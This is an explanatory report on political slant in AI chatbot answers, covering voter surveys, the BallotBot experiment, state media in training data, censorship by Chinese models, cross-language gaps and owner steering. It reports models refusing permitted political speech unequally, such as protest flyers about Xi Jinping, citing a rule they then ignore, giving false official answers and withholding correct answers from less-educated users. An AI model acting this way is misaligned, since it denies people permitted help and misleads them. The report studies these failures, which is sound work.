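Fewer people say they would ask for advice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, de León, Votta and colleagues asked 1,220 people how likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Ten percent said they were likely to, 77 percent said they were unlikely to and 13 percent were unsure. The question is broad, so someone who planned to ask about housing policy could have answered "likely" without wanting to know which party to choose.

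De León and colleagues extrapolate the result to 1.8 million citizens. This seems too high for the number of voters, because it is about a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. The researchers also suspect that some respondents hid their plans because they thought others would disapprove. Nearly seven in ten respondents worried about other people getting incorrect political information from AI.

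### What voters learn from chatbots

Any harm from slanted answers has to be weighed against what people learn from chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports experiments by the AI Security Institute with 2,858 people in Britain. Participants said how strongly they believed true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4, Claude or Mistral) or a search engine.

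Both methods increased people's knowledge by the same amount. In follow-up experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbots to be sycophantic or persuasive, and people still learned as much. This is good evidence against the fear that people who research politics with a chatbot end up misinformed. The models tested are old, but newer ones can also search the web.

However, a test of true and false claims would miss much of the harm slant can do, such as giving people a mistaken idea of how certain each side's figures are. A search engine is also not a neutral baseline. Damião and colleagues found that search results were often more skewed than chatbot answers in which parties they mentioned.

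The experiment closest to the example of the minimum-wage voter took place in California. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot on GPT-4o mini that answered questions using the state's official voter guide. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 voters and assigned each to one of three real ballot measures: an $18 minimum wage, wider powers for cities to control rents, or tougher penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could use the chatbot, and the other half could read the same guide online.

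The chatbot did not help with basic questions, which people could answer from the start of the guide. On questions that required reading further, chatbot users were 18 percent more accurate and 10 percent faster. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

The chatbot also seemed to make people more curious. Its users spent 80 percent longer looking into an aspect of the measure they had said was important to their vote, and were 73 percent more likely to look up other measures when given the chance. The official guide is 144 pages long, and many voters who receive it read only a few pages.

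These gains did not last. A week later, participants took a similar quiz without the guide or the chatbot, and the two groups did equally well. Neither group gave better reasons for their voting intentions. People had apparently used the chatbot to look things up without remembering more afterwards. This may not matter much for someone filling in a ballot at home, who can keep the chatbot open while deciding.

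Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or vote choice, though the estimates for vote choice were imprecise. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with a chatbot version of a voting advice application. The chatbot improved people's knowledge of where parties stood without changing how they rated the parties.

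Both tools carry less risk of slant than an ordinary chatbot. BallotBot drew only on the official guide, which contains an impartial analysis of each measure and arguments submitted by both sides. A commercial chatbot selects from whatever its search finds, which may include partisan sites that look like local news. The participants were also not typical, since 80 percent were highly educated and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about three to one. The California results show how much a chatbot with good sources can help a voter who uses it, but a general-purpose chatbot could help less with the same measure.

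## Settings in which a slanted answer does most harm

How much harm a slanted answer does depends on who gets it and what she does with it. Five criteria help to judge its severity:

1. What hangs on the answer. A vote matters more than settling an argument with a friend.
2. Whether the user can check it. She can look up an official estimate of job losses, but probably not what a school-board candidate said at a meeting.
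3. Whether she has other sources, which may correct a slant even if she never sets out to check anything.
4. How many people get the same slant. Errors that differ from user to user partly cancel out, while errors in the same direction add up.
5. Whether she can undo the decision. She can rewrite an essay but can't take back a vote.

Low risk on one criterion can offset high risk on the others. A slanted answer about a presidential candidate may reach millions of people and affect an election whose result stands for four years. But voters have many other sources on these candidates, and even models told to argue for Harris or Trump shifted Americans' preferences by only a few points.

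The table applies the criteria to five other settings, ordered from most to least serious. An asterisk marks an entry with at least some support from studies or reporting. The other entries and the order of the rows are based on reasoning.

| Setting | What hangs on it | Checking | Other sources | Reach of one slant | Undoing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with controlled media | Views of those in power | Hard | Few, often with the same slant* | Everyone who asks in the language* | Often impossible by voting |
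| Steering by a chatbot's owner | Whatever the owner chooses | Hard if answers stay on topic* | Depends on the subject | All users at once | Easy for the owner, not for voters |
| Little-known local contest | A minor office | Hard | Few* | A small electorate | At the next election |
| User with less education or weaker English | The same as for others | Harder | Fewer* | One group of users* | The same as for others |
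| Classroom, newsroom or government office | A lesson, story or decision | Usually possible | Many | Pupils, readers or citizens | Often possible by correction |

### Little-known contests and late decisions

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who say they use chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. In those races, the chatbot has few sources to draw on, and voters have little else to check its answer against.

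Even in a Senate race, a chatbot can give a voter more information about one candidate than the other. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It described Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on immigration in some detail. It had found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and explained that it had avoided giving her "generic Democratic positions without evidence". That was careful, but Johnson still got a fuller picture of the candidate who had published more.

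The voters in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* differed widely in how much they checked the chatbots' answers. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's Republican primary was the most libertarian, and it suggested Brad Raffensperger. He said afterwards that he was not sure everything was correct. Rikki Powers of Baltimore, who had spent about 20 hours researching his previous vote, spent one hour with Claude and checked some of its links. Robert Siebelink filled in his long California ballot in under half an hour and called it the most informed voting he had ever done.

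He may have been right, but his confidence is poor evidence of it. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR that users may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". David Rand, who has run many of the persuasion experiments, took more precautions when choosing candidates in a school-board election. He gave the AI a video of an hour-long candidates' forum, so he knew where its information came from. He then showed his choices to friends who followed local politics, and they agreed with his reasoning.

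These reporters' examples show that people fill in ballots this way, but not how many do or whether anyone chose the wrong candidate.

Some of the evidence about undecided voters comes from older experiments with search engines. Damião and colleagues cite findings that search rankings favouring one candidate can shift the voting intentions of up to 20 percent of undecided voters. They add that more voters now decide late, when campaign information affects them most. In a local race with 2,000 voters, 300 of them undecided, a 20 percent shift would be 60 votes, which could change a close result.

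That figure is an upper limit, and it would apply only if all 300 saw the same skewed ranking and nothing else changed their minds. Real voters also talk to neighbours and get leaflets, and a shift in intention during an experiment may fade before polling day. A chatbot may have more influence than a list of links because it gives one finished answer, or less because many of its answers are fairly balanced. The main reason to rank local contests above national ones for harm is therefore that voters have fewer other sources of information about them. Gemini's advice also helped the least interested German voters most, a benefit to weigh against the risk.

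### Countries where the state controls the media

A government can influence chatbots it does not own by controlling the text they learn from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process for China. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that matched these articles.

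About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would remove little of the material.

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state-controlled news had a weaker effect in the same direction, so the general tone of Chinese writing does not explain all of the scripts' effect.

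The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the same models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants judged pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from. They found the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government in 75 percent of comparisons about China, but their choices on other subjects were no better than chance.

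In a further test of 37 countries, older versions of GPT and Claude tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language than in English if the country had less press freedom. Solomon Messing, a member of the team, repeated the test with current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, where −1 is the strongest possible. This correlation could have causes other than state media, such as how people write about their leaders when criticism is dangerous, but the retraining experiment makes state media a plausible part of the explanation.

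Small languages are probably the most exposed. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supplied at most 0.6 percent of the English web text in a large training collection, but 7.8 percent of the Belarusian and 17.8 percent of the Uyghur. State media here includes editorially independent public broadcasters, which supplied all of the 7.7 percent for one form of Norwegian. In Belarusian and Uyghur, however, nearly 60 percent of the state-media pages came from outlets under state control.

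Independent broadcasters have unintentionally added to the imbalance by blocking the programs that collect web text. Among English-language state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump in that share mainly to this blocking.

The severity of the harm depends on what else the user can read. A Belarusian who questions an American chatbot in her own language may get a milder account of her government than an English speaker would, but a franker one than her newspapers print. These studies cannot show that she ends up worse informed, because they compare answers across languages without comparing them to the local press. The danger is greatest if she treats the chatbot as an independent check on her newspapers, because it may have been trained on them.

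### Refusals and official answers

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so many users there depend on domestic chatbots, which by law must uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

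Users can at least tell that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but not when it gives a false answer. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while the Chinese government held him in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

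Pan and Xu cannot prove that regulation caused the difference, but they found a much smaller gap on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability does not explain it well. General caution about politics does not explain it well either. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sent models political requests that differed only in the country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

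American models also treat governments unequally. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models, nearly all American, for flyers and poems criticising political leaders and governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 percent of those about freer countries. The board sent its requests from Australia, which has strong protections for free expression.

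*'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material, so this unequal treatment is avoidable.

In the Oversight Board's tests, some models gave replies citing a policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised Trump or King Charles when asked. A user who got only the first reply would think the rule applied to every leader. The Board used few prompts and could not determine why the models behaved this way.

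Developers can undo some of these restrictions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model researchers built from it acknowledged the evidence. This helps companies that adapt Chinese models, but not people who use the originals.

### The same dispute in different languages

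Even the newest American models can answer questions about international disputes differently in different languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash evaluate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. This produced 67,200 scores, or ten for each combination of model, statement and language.

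The answers were closer to Russia's side in the languages of countries where the public views Russia more favourably and the government gives Ukraine less support, though they did not necessarily take that side. Two members of a bilingual family could still ask the same question in different languages and get a different balance of views, and neither could tell from her own answer.

A model tuned for one country's language does not necessarily favour that country. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four open models on Russian claims about the war. Lapa, which is tuned for Ukrainian, supported the factual or Ukrainian position less than the models did on average, and the gap was widest in Russian. Saiga, which is tuned for Russian, supported that position more than average.

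Someone who knows two languages can ask the same question in both and compare the answers, which should work fairly well with models whose answers change with the language. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English.

Switching languages works badly with models that give the official line in every language. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave nearly identical refusals and official answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English on a ten-question test about Taiwan's sovereignty in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Any scoring of that dispute depends on a view of which answers are right, but zeros in both languages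 show that switching between them would not have helped.

Web search can widen the gap between answers in different languages. Li and colleagues gave four older models, including GPT-4o, state-media articles to read before they answered questions about disputed territories. Answers differed most across languages when the models read only English-language articles from the country whose language the question used. They differed less when the models read articles from all the countries claiming the territory, but these more consistent answers were also the least accurate when measured against Wikipedia.

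### Users with less education or weaker English

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 3 all performed worse for users with less formal education or weaker English. Users from outside the United States fared particularly badly if they had little education, but more education removed much of their disadvantage. In some cases a model told one user it did not want to guess and mislead her, but gave other users the correct answer.

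This is a quality-of-service harm, found in models that newer ones have since replaced. The June 2026 audit found less complete voting information in Spanish than in English, so unequal service still occurs, though the audit compared languages and not levels of education. Neither result shows that these users get more politically slanted answers.

Slanted answers may do more harm to people with limited political knowledge because they are less able to make up for the slant. According to Stanford Impact Labs, they are the least likely to use voter guides, so they are less likely to have one to compare with a chatbot's answer. They may also have fewer ways to get the problem corrected, because, as Weidinger and colleagues pointed out, anti-discrimination law does not typically protect people on the basis of education or class.

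### Steering by an owner

A company can slant a chatbot's answers in minutes by changing its instructions, whereas a slant that comes from training text took years to form. Waight and colleagues recount that after Grok made unprompted remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025, xAI acknowledged that a change to its response software had steered Grok towards a particular political topic.

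Users could detect this steering from a single answer because it brought South African politics into a conversation about baseball. If the change had affected only questions about South Africa, each answer would have stayed on topic, and a user who knew little about the country would have had no obvious reason to be suspicious. In the eight-week basic-income trial, hidden arguments that fitted the conversation raised users' ratings of bias only slightly.

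The Grok episode is therefore good evidence that people notice clumsy steering, but weak evidence that they would notice careful steering. Public cases are probably the conspicuous ones, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how often owners steer their chatbots.

An owner would also have to choose between persuading people and staying unnoticed, because open arguments shifted opinions in the laboratory, but hidden arguments had very little effect in the trial.

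Deliberately slanting answers just before an election could do harm that is hard to correct. If a model's owner slanted its answers for the last three days before the vote and then restored the old instructions, any votes this had influenced would still count. Outside checks would catch the change only if they ran almost daily.

### Classrooms, newsrooms and government offices

Professionals usually have more time and skill to check an answer than a voter filling in a ballot does. But if they miss a slant, it can reach people who never used the chatbot and do not know that anyone did.

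The closest measurements test the kind of text that people who rely on models for political information might request. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models invented scenarios in which one country's forces commit a crime against another country, then swapped the two countries' names. A biased model might call the same action a "security operation" in one version and an "invasion" in the other. The models also had to classify the action legally, rate its severity and defend each side.

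A model judge scored each pair of answers from 0 for equal treatment to 15 for the most unequal. For countries in conflict or tension, the models averaged between 2.9 and 5.0. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since the scores were above zero even for fictional countries and for real pairs such as France and Germany. But every model scored between 0.5 and 2.1 points higher for countries in conflict or tension than for these comparison pairs.

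Abboud and colleagues mention journalists and legal or policy professionals as likely users, but they measured only the models' text, not anyone's finished work. The broadcasters' study of news answers likewise assessed assistants' answers rather than what newsrooms published. An editor might remove a loaded word, or might miss that a draft cites a specific treaty against one country and only vague "legal concerns" against the other.

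The concern about classrooms is inferred from tests of essays and summaries. Thirty pupils who ask the same chatbot the same question may all get the same slant, and they know less about the subject than their teacher does. But the teacher can compare the answers, which would expose a slant that no single pupil could see.

A government official might rely on a slanted summary when deciding a policy or an individual case. American agencies can ask vendors about bias tests, but these tests do not measure how a slanted answer affects officials' decisions. Someone who loses a benefit because of a slanted summary may be able to appeal, but she could challenge the slant itself only if she learned what the official had relied on.
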